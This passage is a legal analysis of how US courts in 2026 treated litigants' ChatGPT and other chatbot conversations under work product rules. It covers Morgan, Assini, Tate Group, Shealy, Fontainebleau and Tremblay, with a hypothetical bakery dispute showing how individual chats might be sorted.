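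She also cited cases about older kinds of notes. A federal court in Georgia had protected a plaintiff's diary in 1988. Another in New Mexico had protected the opinions and legal theories in a pro se plaintiff's diaries, agendas and notebooks, and one in New York had protected a pro se litigant's notes about a deposition. A prompt in which Morgan tests an argument resembles a page of such a notebook. The chatbot's output is less similar because Morgan did not write it, but the rule also covers material that someone else prepares "for" a party.

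The judge acknowledged that the rule's heightened protection for mental impressions does not cover a party's own. An opponent who proved substantial need might therefore obtain a pro se litigant's theories along with the facts, while the same theories in a lawyer's memorandum would probably stay private. That is hard to reconcile with her statement in the same order that pro se litigants should have the same protections as represented ones. She could have avoided the problem by treating a pro se litigant as his own representative.

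Her policy argument was that requiring a lawyer's involvement before protecting AI materials would unfairly put pro se litigants at a further disadvantage. Courts hold them to the same standard as everyone else, and each must act as both party and advocate. She thought widespread access to AI might, for the first time, make that double role manageable. She also wrote that requiring a lawyer's involvement "finds no support in the rule's text."

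### Two grounds for distinguishing Heppner

*Heppner* did not bind Dominguez Braswell, and she gave two reasons why it would not have decided Morgan's case even if it had. First, *Heppner* was a criminal case, while Morgan's was a civil case under a rule that protects a party's work as well as counsel's. Second, Heppner had acted entirely apart from his lawyer, which left a gap between party and attorney. "No such gap exists in the pro se context," she wrote, because the party and the advocate are the same person.

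Morgan could rely on both grounds, but a represented person in a civil suit can rely only on the first. The text of the rule covers what such a person prepares, because he is still a party. But if he works without telling his lawyers, there is the same gap between party and counsel as in *Heppner*. Lanphear reads *Morgan* as leaving this situation open but thinks its discussion of the text favors protection. The text is the better guide, since Rule 26(b)(3) does not mention such a gap.

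On the second ground, Dominguez Braswell also concedes a good deal to Rakoff. She accepts that work product protection depends on a connection with an advocate, and finds that connection in the pro se litigant himself. The first ground challenges Rakoff's approach more directly. He framed his question around "a pending criminal investigation", so a civil judge can fairly say that he was answering a different question. But Rakoff also disagreed with *Shih*, a civil case, so the distinction is less clear than Dominguez Braswell's order suggests.

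### Email, privacy and waiver

Dominguez Braswell accepted that popular chatbots collect users' data for training and other purposes, but she did not think this removed every expectation of privacy. She asked whether everyone with a Gmail account has given up all confidentiality because Google can access their messages. In *United States v. Warshak*, the Sixth Circuit held in 2010 that people reasonably expect privacy in emails stored with a commercial provider. The Supreme Court later held in *Carpenter v. United States* that a person does not automatically lose an expectation of privacy because a third party holds the information.

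Both cases concern the Fourth Amendment, which limits government searches. The judge acknowledged that this is a wholly different legal framework from work product, and she took from the cases only the general principle that sending information through someone else's system does not forfeit all privacy.

She then suggested that the case for privacy is arguably stronger for chatbots than for email, because companies design chatbots to engage people, simulate empathy and invite candor. This argument is less convincing than the comparison with Gmail, which starts from an expectation that courts already accept as reasonable. She cited research showing that people often confide in chatbots without understanding what happens to the information afterwards. That is a good reason to regulate the companies, but it also suggests that many users expect more privacy than they have.

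Morgan could keep work product protection without winning the argument about privacy. Dominguez Braswell applied the same waiver rule as Patti and thought an opponent was highly unlikely to obtain someone's AI conversations "absent some legal process to compel it."

That qualification is sensible, because otherwise an opponent could create a waiver just by demanding the material. A court has to decide whether the conversations are protected before deciding whether the opponent may use legal process to get them.

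### Why Morgan had to name the tool

Once V2X showed that the tool's name was relevant, Morgan had to show that the name was work product. He asserted that a party's choice of software reveals its mental impressions, its strategy and how it spends its legal resources. Dominguez Braswell found this conclusory because Morgan had not explained how the name alone would reveal any of these things.

Some authority supports protecting choices as well as documents. In *Sporck v. Peil* (1985), the Third Circuit protected a lawyer's selection of certain documents out of thousands, even though the other side had seen them all. Dominguez Braswell cited the case but saw no need to decide how far it reached. She acknowledged that a tool's name might reveal strategy in some contexts. For example, V2X would learn something about Morgan's plans from the name of a program that only calculates damages for whistleblowers,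 but almost nothing from the name "ChatGPT."

V2X also had a good reason to ask, because Morgan appeared to have already put some of its confidential information into an AI system, and V2X could not assess the risk without knowing which one. The judge gave Morgan ten days to name any AI platform he had used with material that V2X had designated confidential. Morgan did not have to name a tool he had used only for legal research or drafting. V2X then had ten days to report whether it wanted anything more from the court. The judge also barred both sides from putting confidential material into most mainstream chatbots.

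### Assini v. Hayward: a subpoena to OpenAI

In *Assini v Hayward* (2026), opponents of another pro se litigant tried the kind of legal process that Dominguez Braswell had mentioned. The New York Supreme Court, Nassau County, which is a trial court despite its name, decided the case. Fred Assini and Jason Napolitano were suing several people and companies, partly on behalf of a business called Alpha Tech Lending. One defendant, John Recchio, represented himself, while a law firm represented his co-defendants, including the company Recchio Equity Capital.

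The plaintiffs subpoenaed OpenAI for records from Recchio's accounts and later amended the subpoena. The amended version covered the prompts, uploads and outputs he had used to write anything he filed or sent to the court, the plaintiffs or their lawyers. It also covered every exchange that referred to the two men, Alpha Tech, the claims and defenses, or papers for use in the case. The plaintiffs argued that these materials were relevant to Recchio's factual assertions. He asked the court to quash (cancel) the subpoena because the materials were preparation for litigation.

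Justice Rhonda Fischer quashed both versions of the subpoena on June 4, 2026. Lee, Ryan and colleagues (2026), in *When Your Litigation Team Uses ChatGPT*, write that the plaintiffs demanded Recchio's full ChatGPT account. The amended subpoena was slightly narrower because it excluded conversations unrelated to the case, but it would still have given the plaintiffs most of what he had asked ChatGPT about them.

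### Why a demand to the provider is different

Gilbarco had asked Warner herself for her ChatGPT materials. A person who receives such a request can review the conversations, hand over what is unprotected, and withhold and log the rest. If the opponent subpoenas OpenAI instead, the user can't sort them first. OpenAI has little way of knowing which prompts contain trial strategy, and its own case isn't at stake. The user has to learn of the subpoena and object before OpenAI complies.

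Protection therefore depends largely on whether the user is notified. In its instructions for lawyers seeking user data, OpenAI (2026) promises to review civil requests carefully and to notify users before disclosing anything, "where legally possible and appropriate." A user who misses the notice or does not know how to respond could lose the chance to claim work product protection.

Recchio's experience shows how easily this could happen. He filed both an ordinary motion to quash and an order to show cause, a faster procedure in which the court specifies how the applicant must notify everyone concerned. The court required him to serve OpenAI by tracked overnight mail, but he filed no proof that he had. Fischer held that she therefore lacked jurisdiction over the faster application and denied it. He won only because he had also filed the ordinary motion.

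The provider's records may also be more complete than the user's. Colorado Lawyer's *From Prompt to Production* notes that a court order required OpenAI to preserve all ChatGPT users' chats regardless of their privacy preferences. While such an order is in force, a subpoena to the company could reach conversations that the user has deleted.

However, the Stored Communications Act, a federal law passed in 1986, restricts when companies that carry or store electronic communications may disclose their contents. Colorado Lawyer writes that it may prohibit AI providers from handing over users' communications in response to a civil subpoena. The Act would not stop a judge from ordering Recchio to produce his own copies. A civil opponent may therefore have to ask the user first, even if the provider has better records.

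How the Act applies to chatbots is unsettled, because Congress wrote it decades before they existed and divided providers into two categories. Stanford CIS (2026) examined a government affidavit supporting a warrant for ChatGPT records. The government appeared to regard prompts and responses as the contents of electronic communications, but the affidavit did not clearly put OpenAI in either category. The affidavit might also have been a standard form copied from an email case, so it is weak evidence of a considered government position.

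Fischer did not discuss the Act. She treated the dispute as one about work product, so she could decide it without classifying OpenAI. Other judges considering similar subpoenas may have to classify it.

### What Fischer decided under New York law

New York's Civil Practice Law and Rules govern discovery in the state's civil courts. They generally require full disclosure of everything material and necessary to a case, but section 3101(d) conditionally protects materials that a party prepares in anticipation of litigation. New York courts require the party seeking protection to show that it prepared the material "solely" for that purpose. The opponent can then get the material only by showing much the same need that the federal rule requires.

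The plaintiffs relied on *Heppner*. Fischer contrasted it, as a criminal case, with *Morgan*. She quoted at length from Dominguez Braswell's reasoning about pro se litigants and privacy and found it persuasive. She did not explain why a decision about the federal rule should control the meaning of the state rule, but the two are similar enough that relying on it was reasonable.

A larger gap is that Fischer did not apply the "solely" test to the two kinds of material in the subpoena. The prompts Recchio used to write motions would probably pass it. But the subpoena also covered every exchange that mentioned Alpha Tech, and any ordinary business question he asked ChatGPT about the company before anyone thought of suing would not be litigation preparation. Recchio himself had suggested narrowing the subpoena as an alternative, but Fischer quashed it entirely. She left room for another attempt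 by ruling that OpenAI need not produce records "unless a further court order should issue."

Commentators attribute several comparisons to *Assini* that do not appear in the official decision. Lee and colleagues write that Fischer equated AI use with cloud storage. Both they and Spencer Fane's *Courts Begin Shielding AI Prompts and Outputs From Discovery* (2026) report that she agreed with Recchio's comparison of ChatGPT to notes on a legal pad or a conversation with a colleague. The decision mentions neither a legal pad nor cloud storage. Lee and colleagues also credit Fischer with a sentence about reasonable expectations of privacy that she quoted from *Morgan*.

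These mistakes could mislead someone using the case to support attorney-client privilege, because a finding that ChatGPT is as confidential as cloud storage would help that argument. Fischer protected Recchio's preparation for litigation but made no separate finding about how confidential ChatGPT is.

Fischer also criticized Recchio's use of AI, writing that it "frustrates the litigation" and could not go "unfettered". She warned him that he might face sanctions if he broke the state courts' new rules on AI, known as Part 161, but she denied the plaintiffs' requests to sanction him and restrict his filings. Midpage's *AI on Trial in New York* explains that Part 161 took effect on June 1, three days before her decision. The rules do not prohibit AI or require litigants to disclose its use, but they include a model rule requiring users to check their papers for invented cases and other fabricated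 material.

An appeal by the plaintiffs could produce a ruling with more authority than any of the trial court decisions. The appeals court might also decide whether the second half of the subpoena was really about litigation preparation.

### Tate Group: a businessman who already had lawyers

One day before *Assini*, Judge Grant Dorfman of the Texas Business Court ruled in *Tate Group Automotive v. Legacy Automotive Capital*. The lawsuit concerns the buyout of a car dealership (Martínez, 2026, *Texas Judge Shields Some ChatGPT Chats As Work Product*). Kris Tate is the plaintiff company's principal and not a lawyer, according to Nelson Mullins' *Everything’s Bigger in Texas, Including Work Product Protection for AI Chats*. He had discussed the dispute with ChatGPT. According to Minerva26's *Your Protective Order Wasn’t Written for ChatGPT* (2026), he had lawyers but used the chatbot without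 their direction.

Tate Group withheld the conversations as attorney work product, although no attorney had made them. The defendants argued that a non-lawyer's conversations with an AI tool could not be work product, and that Tate had in any case waived any protection by giving the material to ChatGPT.

Dorfman read the conversations in private before ruling. Schwegmann and Barnes (2026), in *What the Feds Took, Texas May Protect*, give the fullest account of his approach. He found that the conversations "plainly appear on their face" to meet the definition in Texas Rule 192.5(a)(1), which covers "material prepared or mental impressions developed" by or for a party in anticipation of litigation. He ordered Tate Group to produce the pages that did not qualify, but most of the material stayed protected.

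This gives the ruling a firmer factual basis than *Warner* or *Assini*, where Patti and Fischer protected whole categories of chats without reading them. Dorfman's method takes more of a judge's time, but it deals better with conversations that mix case strategy with other business.

On waiver, Dorfman followed *Warner* and *Morgan* and found that Tate had not lost the protection by using ChatGPT.

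### Why the Texas court rejected Heppner

Foley & Lardner's *Texas Business Court Weighs In on Discoverability of AI Prompts* (2026) says Dorfman expressly rejected *Heppner*, while Spencer Fane writes that Dorfman found the case did not apply because the Texas rule governed. These accounts are compatible, because the defendants wanted Dorfman to require a lawyer's involvement, as Rakoff had, but the Texas rule he had to apply expressly covers work by a party.

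Dorfman and Rakoff disagreed about whether the material was work product at all, and Rakoff never reached the question of waiver. Schwegmann and Barnes separate these two questions. Their account is more accurate than Foley & Lardner's, which presents the disagreement as one about whether using AI waives work product protection.

Minerva26 calls the Texas rule an outlier, argues that Tate won only because that rule contains the word "party", and warns lawyers not to use the decision in federal court. But the federal rule also protects documents prepared "by or for another party". Schwegmann and Barnes acknowledge that the two rules say nearly the same thing and attribute the different results to how courts read them. Yet they treat Rakoff's reading as the federal one, although Patti and Dominguez Braswell had read the federal rule much as Dorfman read the Texas rule.

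The Texas definition of work product includes mental impressions that a party develops, whereas the federal rule gives its special protection only to those of an attorney or other representative. This difference would matter if an opponent showed substantial need for Tate's conversations, but it does not affect whether they are work product. A federal judge in a civil case could therefore follow Dorfman's main reasoning and stay within the text of the federal rule.

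Tate's position in the company might help him under the federal rule too. The plaintiff was Tate Group, and a company can prepare for a lawsuit only through people. A court could treat Tate, its principal, as a "representative" and give his opinions the stronger protection, much as Stein protected the impressions of non-lawyer investigators in *Felder*. Heppner could not easily have made this argument, because he was himself the defendant.

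### The list of documents Tate gave to ChatGPT

Tate Group kept most of the conversations private but had to identify the discovery documents that Tate had shared with ChatGPT. According to Baker Donelson, the order required it to list them by Bates number, the page numbering lawyers use to track documents in a lawsuit. The list had to include material that the protective order covered.

Dorfman drew on *Morgan* for this, but Dominguez Braswell had ordered much less. She required Morgan to name his tool because the name revealed nothing about his thinking. A list of uploaded documents can reveal a lot, and Minerva26 recognizes its tactical value, calling it "a deposition waiting to happen." If Legacy had produced 9,000 documents and Tate had uploaded 12, the list would show which 12 he considered important. The Third Circuit had protected a lawyer's selection of documents in *Sporck* for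 this reason.

The order is easier to justify for Legacy's confidential documents, because Legacy had a legitimate interest in knowing where they had gone. That interest does not extend to documents not marked confidential. A narrower order could have required Tate Group to list only the confidential documents. Legacy could then have checked for misuse, and the list would have revealed less about Tate's thinking. Dorfman left open whether Tate had breached the protective order by uploading the confidential documents.

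### Protection for a represented party acting alone

Of the three rulings, only *Tate Group* protects a represented party who used AI without a lawyer's direction. Morgan and Recchio had no lawyers, so their judges did not have to decide whether a represented party must involve a lawyer in the AI use for it to be protected.

Some commentary obscures this. Lee and colleagues write that all four civil decisions, including *Warner*, distinguish *Heppner* on the ground that ordinary civil litigation has no gap between party and counsel. But Patti issued his order in *Warner* a week before Rakoff's memorandum in *Heppner* came out, so he could not have distinguished it. *Tate Group* also did involve such a gap, since Tate had lawyers and did not involve them. Baker Donelson likewise says the critical distinction is whether the user is both party and advocate, even though it lists *Tate Group*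 among the decisions protecting AI use.

Tate won despite the gap because the judge asked who had prepared the material and why, and the rule did not require a lawyer's involvement. The same reasoning would protect a hospital manager who asks Claude about the weak points in her employer's defense before she meets its lawyers. She would also have a reason to keep that conversation separate from questions about running the hospital, because Dorfman protected only the parts prepared for litigation.

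*Tate Group* is nevertheless a weak precedent. Schwegmann and Barnes explain that Dorfman ruled in a minute entry, a short record of a decision, under a local procedure for handling disputes by letter. The entry is not final, cannot be appealed as it stands and does not bind other courts. Dorfman allowed the parties to file a formal motion if they wanted a definitive ruling. He also called the issue novel and noted that every case the parties had cited was from 2026.

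Lawyers for a represented party in federal court may do better to start with the text of Rule 26(b)(3) and older decisions such as *Shih*, and use *Tate Group* as an example of a judge applying similar words to a chatbot. They can still expect opposition. By August, the Wisconsin Law Journal (2026) reported that the judge in another civil case, *Shealy v. Seaside Investments*, had followed *Heppner* and required counsel's direction.

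## A Massachusetts loan dispute and Fontainebleau v. Boteach: limits on protection

On June 16, 2026, a Massachusetts judge ordered a businessman to hand over ChatGPT material that his girlfriend had made for him. In October, a federal magistrate judge in Florida ruled that a defendant could not withhold all of his AI chats but could claim protection for individual ones. A criminal investigation partly explains the result in *Heppner*, but it cannot explain these two, because both cases were civil.

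### The gas station loan

The Massachusetts case, *Shealy v. Seaside Investments, LLC*, grew out of a deal for a gas station in Boston's South End. In January 2025 the two sides signed a purchase agreement and a promissory note, a written promise to repay a loan. Published accounts differ on who failed to pay. Nixon Peabody's *Lessons from Shealy v. Seaside* (2026) reports that Earl Wade Shealy Jr. accuses the defendants of defaulting, and that they had accused him of the same. *Massachusetts court rejects work product protection for AI documents by girlfriend* (Berkman, 2026) describes a dispute over whether Shealy had defaulted on a $2 million note. The defendants also wanted documents about Shealy's ability to prepay the note, which suggests he was the borrower.

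Seaside wrote to Shealy in May 2025 about a possible default. He emailed the letter and the loan documents to his girlfriend, Debbi Fields, who uploaded them to ChatGPT, had it draft a reply and some other documents, and emailed him the results. She later testified that she had been "like a Xerox". Epstein Becker Green's *Powerful Tool but Not an Attorney* notes that Shealy had a lawyer for the transaction but that neither he nor Fields consulted one about this.

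After the dispute reached court, Shealy produced his emails with Fields but blacked out parts as work product. Judge Debra Squires-Lee of the Business Litigation Session of the Suffolk County Superior Court, a state trial court, ordered him to produce the ChatGPT material.

### Whether Fields was Shealy's representative

The Massachusetts work product rule closely follows the federal one. It protects documents prepared in anticipation of litigation by or for a party or that party's representative. Squires-Lee held that Fields was not a representative. The rule gives attorneys, consultants, insurers and agents as examples, and the judge did not think these extended to a person who was close to a party but had "absolutely no substantive connection to the litigation" or to the party's lawyers. Including such people, she reasoned, would "expand the work product doctrine without meaningful limitation."

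This reasoning is hard to reconcile with the words "for a party". Shealy was a party, and Fields made the documents for him at his request, so they seem to qualify whether or not she was his representative. Neither Nixon Peabody nor Epstein Becker Green reports an answer to that argument. The judge's worry about limits is also less serious than it sounds, because the rule covers only documents prepared in anticipation of litigation. It may cover a friend's draft reply to a default letter, but not a friend's help with ordinary bookkeeping.

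Fields's testimony could have supported either side. If she only copied papers into ChatGPT and returned the output, she had no role in planning the case. But someone who only carries out a party's instructions resembles the party's agent, and the rule lists agents as representatives.

### How the judge distinguished Morgan

Shealy's side relied on *Morgan* and *Warner*. Squires-Lee answered that both involved pro se litigants, who were acting as both party and advocate, whereas Shealy had "sophisticated, capable counsel." She found his case closer to *Heppner*, in which a represented man used AI without his lawyers' direction. She held that a romantic partner's requests to an AI program for legal help, and the program's output, are not work product "unless performed at the direction of counsel."

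Kurt Fliegauf, a Boston litigator whom Berkman quotes, thinks this reconciles *Morgan* with *Heppner* because a person without a lawyer may need AI to develop legal theories, while a represented person does not. That is a reasonable policy, but protection under the rule does not depend on whether a party needed to prepare the document. *Morgan* also relied on the civil rule's coverage of a party's own work, which applies whether or not the party has a lawyer.

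*Tate Group* would have been a more useful precedent for Shealy because Dorfman had protected a represented businessman who used ChatGPT on his own. But Tate typed his own prompts, so the judge could have distinguished that case because of Fields.

Squires-Lee had given more protection to a client working alone the year before. WilmerHale's *Notable Developments In Massachusetts Law* (2025) describes her July 2025 decision in *Allen v. Christensen*, in which WilmerHale lawyers represented the winning side. The plaintiff said he had written a detailed chronology for his lawyers, and the defendants objected that nothing showed he had sent it to them. She protected it anyway, noting that clients often write such chronologies to refresh their memories before talking to a lawyer.

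Heppner also said he had made his reports so he could talk to his lawyers, and he gave them the contents. Under *Allen* he would have had a good argument for protection, so it is surprising that the judge who decided *Allen* found *Heppner* persuasive. The two Massachusetts rulings are easier to reconcile with each other, because the chronology was the plaintiff's own work, meant for counsel, whereas Fields produced a draft reply to Seaside without any lawyer's involvement.

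*Allen* also limits how much privilege a client loses by sharing legal advice. The plaintiff had forwarded some of his lawyers' emails to relatives years before he sued, and the defendants argued that this waived privilege for all his other communications with counsel on the same subject. Squires-Lee disagreed, because the plaintiff had not tried to use the forwarded emails in the lawsuit. The same reasoning should help a client who pastes one of his lawyer's emails into a chatbot. Even if a court decided that he had waived privilege for that email, he would not necessarily lose it for his other communications with the lawyer.

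### The girlfriend, the missing lawyer or ChatGPT

The ruling in *Shealy* depended on Fields's position together with the lawyer's absence, and little on the use of AI. Fields would still not have been a representative if she had written the reply without ChatGPT, so the result would presumably have been the same. But the exception for counsel's direction would have applied if Shealy's lawyer had asked Fields to run the papers through ChatGPT.

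The outcome would be uncertain if Shealy had typed the prompts himself. Nixon Peabody says the judge indicated, but did not hold, that a party's own AI documents may also lack protection without counsel's direction. Epstein Becker Green goes further and says counsel must direct the use of AI for it to be protected. Nixon Peabody's reading is more accurate, because the holding mentions only a romantic partner. The comparison with *Heppner* suggests that Squires-Lee might rule against a party who typed the prompts himself, but the words "by a party" and her decision in *Allen* would both help him.

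Jonathan Handler, a Boston litigator, also plays down the role of AI. In Day Pitney's *Work product privilege doesn't protect AI docs created by girlfriend* (2026), he says the question is whether a romantic partner can be a party's representative, and notes that work product "doesn't have to involve an attorney." Colin Zick of Foley Hoag, whom Berkman also quotes, takes nearly the opposite view, saying that the doctrine protects the work of legal advocates, so there is no reason for it to protect a party who bypasses them, whether personally or through a partner. Handler's view is closer to the text of the rule, while Zick's is closer to what the judge wrote about *Heppner*.

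AI mattered more to a separate claim, that the output was opinion work product. Squires-Lee rejected it, writing that "AI is a tool, not a person" and that nothing ChatGPT produces reveals the thinking of an attorney or other representative. Patti had used almost the same words to protect Warner. Squires-Lee's statement about ChatGPT's output is too broad, because a tool's output can reveal its user's thinking. If a lawyer asks Claude to develop three arguments she has already chosen, the answer will contain her legal theories. This made no difference to Shealy, since neither he nor Fields was an attorney or, in Squires-Lee's view, a representative.

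Nixon Peabody also recommends enterprise tools as more likely to preserve protection. That may be good advice about confidentiality, but an enterprise tool would not have helped Shealy, because Squires-Lee found that his documents were never work product.

### A rabbi's chats about a hotel

In December 2024, the company that owns the Fontainebleau Miami Beach hotel sued Shmuley Boteach, a rabbi and author with a large social media following, for defamation and for interfering with its business. It accused him of a weekslong smear campaign in which he falsely said that the hotel's staff and owner condoned anti-Semitism, according to The Real Deal's *Jeffrey Soffer's Fontainebleau Miami Beach sues "America's Rabbi" for defamation* (2024). The company is seeking punitive damages. U.S. District Judge Michael Moore refused to dismiss the case in September 2025, according to The Real Deal's *Rabbi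 loses bid to dismiss Fontainebleau Miami Beach defamation lawsuit* (2025).

By October 2026 the two sides were gathering evidence on damages, and the hotel wanted Boteach's conversations with AI platforms. He claimed that work product protection covered all of them. On October 21 a magistrate judge ruled that the hotel could have some of his chats about the hotel and its personnel. The reason, according to Law360's *Fontainebleau Wins Access To Some Of Rabbi's AI Chats*, was that the chats could help decide punitive damages by showing whether he intended to harm the company.

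Boteach's state of mind is part of the case against him, so chatbot conversations could matter more here than in *Warner*, where they had little bearing on the claims. If a defendant in his position had asked a chatbot how to make guests cancel their bookings, the exchange would be direct evidence of what he wanted to happen.

### What the Florida ruling allows and what it requires

Crowell & Moring's *Crowell Tracker of Court Rulings on Legal Privilege and Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2026) summarizes *Fontainebleau* as holding that Rule 26(b)(3) can cover material a party prepares on an outside AI platform, even without a lawyer's direction. The magistrate judge asked whether the material was prepared in anticipation of litigation "by or for a party or its representative". Fields's documents might well have qualified under that test, because she made them for Shealy.

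But Boteach could not protect a whole category of documents just by showing that he had made them with AI. Crowell & Moring report that he may still claim protection for particular documents, with evidence that he prepared each one in anticipation of litigation. The judge wrote that a party's "use of AI does not automatically establish either discoverability or protection." The court must consider the purpose and circumstances of each communication.

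Anyone who claims work product protection has to justify it, so the requirement of proof is not new. Boteach was in effect asking for an exception. Patti had upheld Warner's claim to all her AI materials, but Gilbarco had asked only about her use of AI in the lawsuit, most of which would be trial preparation. A request for chats about a hotel also covers conversations that have nothing to do with a lawsuit. Part of the subpoena in *Assini* was just as broad, and Fischer could have handled it as the Florida judge did.

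### Ten chats from one account

Suppose a bakery owner buys $180,000 worth of ovens from a supplier in another state and refuses to pay the last $90,000 because they keep breaking down. On March 20 the supplier's lawyer threatens to sue. The owner hires a lawyer on April 6, and the supplier sues her in federal court on May 11. In June the supplier adds a defamation claim over something she posted about the ovens, then demands every chat in her ChatGPT account about the ovens, the supplier or the dispute. Her lawyer did not ask for any of the chats.

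The table sorts ten of them as a judge might under the Florida ruling.

| Date and subject of the chat | Likely result | Reason, or evidence she needs |
|---|---|---|
| Feb. 3: how many loaves the ovens can bake in an hour | Produce | An ordinary business question, before any dispute |
| March 4: what an error code on an oven means | Produce | She had to get the oven working whether or not anyone sued |
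| March 12: a polite email asking the supplier for repairs | Probably produce | To withhold it, she needs proof that she already expected a lawsuit |
| March 22: what defenses she has if she does not pay | Withhold | The letter of March 20 and her sworn statement that it prompted the chat |
| March 25: how to price wedding cakes | Outside the request | None |
| April 2: how courts choose juries, after she saw a film about a trial | Outside the request | None, but a work product claim would fail because she was only curious |
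| April 8: a timeline of the breakdowns for her new lawyer | Withhold | Proof that she had hired the lawyer, and her sworn statement of why she made the timeline |
| April 20: prices of replacement ovens, then whether buying one would weaken her case | Produce the prices and redact the rest | A sworn statement identifying the messages about the case |
| May 14: a draft answer to the lawsuit, which her brother makes on her account at her request | Probably withhold | The text message in which she asked him to do it |
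| June 1: a post urging other bakeries to boycott the supplier | Produce | She wanted to hurt the supplier's sales, not to prepare for court |

The date of a chat is relevant to whether it is protected, but not decisive. On March 22 nobody had sued her and she had no lawyer, but the supplier had threatened to sue and she was working out how to respond. By June 1 the lawsuit was three weeks old, but her chat about a boycott was still not protected. The supplier would also want that chat most, for the same reason that the hotel wanted Boteach's.

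A judge who required counsel's direction would not protect the chats of March 22 and May 14 or the second part of the April 20 chat. Whether the timeline would be protected is harder to predict. Rakoff would probably have ordered her to produce it, but *Allen* would support withholding it in Massachusetts. Her brother's draft would probably not be protected in Massachusetts under *Shealy*, however strong her evidence that she had asked for it.

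The April 20 chat is easy to divide because she asked two separate questions. If she had asked only "Should I replace the ovens now?", the answer might have covered both her cash flow and her legal position. For documents with two purposes, some courts ask whether the party prepared them because of expected litigation, while others ask whether litigation was the primary reason. New York's state courts, with their "solely" test, would be stricter still. According to Foley & Lardner, Dorfman dealt with mixed material in *Tate Group* by ordering production of particular pages.

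For each chat she withholds, the bakery owner should be ready to explain when she had it, what prompted it and how she meant to use it. A single statement that all her chats were about the lawsuit would not be enough, and it would be false because some were about wedding cakes. She can say that the March 22 chat concerned possible defenses without saying which ones. If the supplier doubts her, she can offer to let the judge read the chat privately.

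The supplier would struggle to show a substantial need for the timeline, because it could still ask her under oath when the ovens broke down and probably has its own service records.

Sorting ten chats might take an afternoon, but someone who has used one account for two years may have thousands. Some people also keep a single conversation open for weeks and use it for all sorts of subjects. If the bakery owner had done this, her lawyer would have to review the conversation message by message, at her expense. A pro se litigant would have to do the same work without help.

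## Tremblay v. OpenAI and Conservation Law Foundation v. Shell: prompts behind evidence and expert opinions

Warner, Tate and Shealy all wanted to keep AI material out of their lawsuits. Other parties show the court something a chatbot produced, or call an expert witness who used one. Their opponents then have a better reason to ask for the prompts, which may show how far to trust the result.

### Testing ChatGPT before suing OpenAI

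In *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, a group of authors sued OpenAI in federal court in California, alleging that it had trained ChatGPT on their books without permission. Before suing, their lawyers asked ChatGPT to summarize the books. Akin Gump's *Court Protects AI Prompt Testing as Work Product in Copyright Suit* (2026) describes how they attached some of the prompts and summaries to the complaint. The lawyers argued that ChatGPT could not have summarized the books so accurately without copying them.

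OpenAI asked for the rest of the tests. Washington Legal Foundation's *Uncharted Waters* (2025) reports that the plaintiffs agreed to hand over the prompts and outputs behind the examples in the complaint. They withheld the others as work product, including "negative" tests that did not support their claims.

Magistrate Judge Robert Illman ordered the plaintiffs to produce everything from their tests on June 24, 2024. eDiscovery Today's *Prompts and Outputs Must Be Produced, Court Rules* (2024) lists the account information of the people who ran the tests, all their prompts and outputs, and their records of the testing process. Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Rejects AI Class Action Plaintiffs’ Cherry-Picking* (2024) reports that Illman did not regard the results as work product at all. The district judge who reviewed his order instead read it as finding that the tests were factual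 work product and that the plaintiffs had waived the protection.

In August 2024 that judge, Araceli Martínez-Olguín, reversed him on the unused tests. McGuireWoods quotes her finding that the prompts "were queries crafted by counsel" and contained counsel's opinions about "how to interrogate ChatGPT." This made them opinion work product. eDiscovery Today's *Motion for Relief in Prompts and Outputs* (2024) reproduces the passage in which she described such work product as "virtually undiscoverable."

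The label mattered because, as Inside Class Actions' *A Closer Look* (2026) explains, an opponent can get factual work product by showing substantial need. OpenAI might have failed that test too, because it runs ChatGPT and could generate as many summaries of the same books as it liked. But it could not easily learn how many times the authors' lawyers had failed before they got a good summary.

### Waiver by using the results

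Martínez-Olguín held that the authors had waived protection for the prompts that supported their claims, but not for work product "not disclosed in the operative complaint."

Suppose a lawyer asks a chatbot about a client's novel 50 times and attaches the four most accurate summaries to the complaint. Illman would have ordered the lawyer to produce all 50 tests, but under Martínez-Olguín's ruling the opponent gets only the four used in the complaint.

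Illman's approach has some merit. Four accurate summaries out of four look like proof of copying, while four out of 50 might be due to luck or to the chatbot's having been trained on some reviews. Federal Rule of Evidence 502 addresses the unfairness of such selective disclosure by extending a party's deliberate waiver to undisclosed material on the same subject if the disclosed and undisclosed material "ought in fairness to be considered together."

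But the complaint only alleged copying, and the plaintiffs would still have to prove it with evidence. If they had offered the four summaries at trial as a fair sample of what ChatGPT does, the argument for seeing the other 46 would have been much stronger. In *Nobles*, when the defense called its investigator as a witness, it lost protection for the parts of his report on the subjects of his testimony. *Tremblay* did not involve testimony, so it is risky authority for a party that wants to prove its case with selected outputs.

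In 2025, another judge in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California followed *Tremblay* in *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC*, a lawsuit by music publishers. Anthropic argued that the publishers' undisclosed prompts, outputs and settings were not protected, but the judge was not persuaded. Both rulings conflict with Squires-Lee's remark in *Shealy* that nothing ChatGPT produces reveals an attorney's thinking.

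*Tremblay* is less helpful to people who write their own prompts, because the federal rule's strongest protection does not cover a party's own thinking. If Warner had run the same tests herself, an opponent with substantial need might have been able to get them.

### What an expert witness has to disclose

Experts who testify are subject to different rules. Most witnesses may only describe what they saw or did, but an expert may give opinions on technical matters that jurors cannot easily check. The other side therefore needs to know in advance how the expert reached those opinions.

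Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 26(a)(2) requires a party to name its expert witnesses before trial. An expert hired to testify usually must also provide a written report that sets out every opinion the expert will give, "the basis and reasons for them", and whatever facts or data the expert took into account. If a party leaves something out, the court can exclude the witness. *Ford expert witness barred from testifying at trial* (Boleman, 2026) describes a Virginia case in which the judge excluded an expert who had not disclosed his interviews with Ford employees.

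Rule 26(b)(4) lets the opponent question a testifying expert under oath before trial, but protects drafts of the report and most communications between the expert and the party's lawyers. The opponent can still get communications about the expert's pay, facts or data from the lawyers that the expert considered, and assumptions from them that the expert relied on. The opponent can get almost nothing from an expert who only advises the lawyers and will not testify.

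When the drafters added the protections for drafts and communications in 2010, they wrote that these would not stop an opponent from exploring how an expert had developed an opinion, and that an expert's notes of testing, for example, would still be discoverable. So if an expert had run the novelist's 50 tests and planned to testify about them, the opponent could probably have obtained all 50.

A recent lawsuit over an explosion that killed three people shows why opponents want such prompts. Koebler (2026), in *Show How 3M Is 0% at Fault*, reports that an expert used ChatGPT to write a report defending 3M in the $61 million case. The headline comes from a prompt that started with the conclusion, which an expert is supposed to reach from the evidence. A lawyer for 3M could have typed the same words without embarrassment, because lawyers are supposed to take their client's side.

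### A historian and Shell's documents

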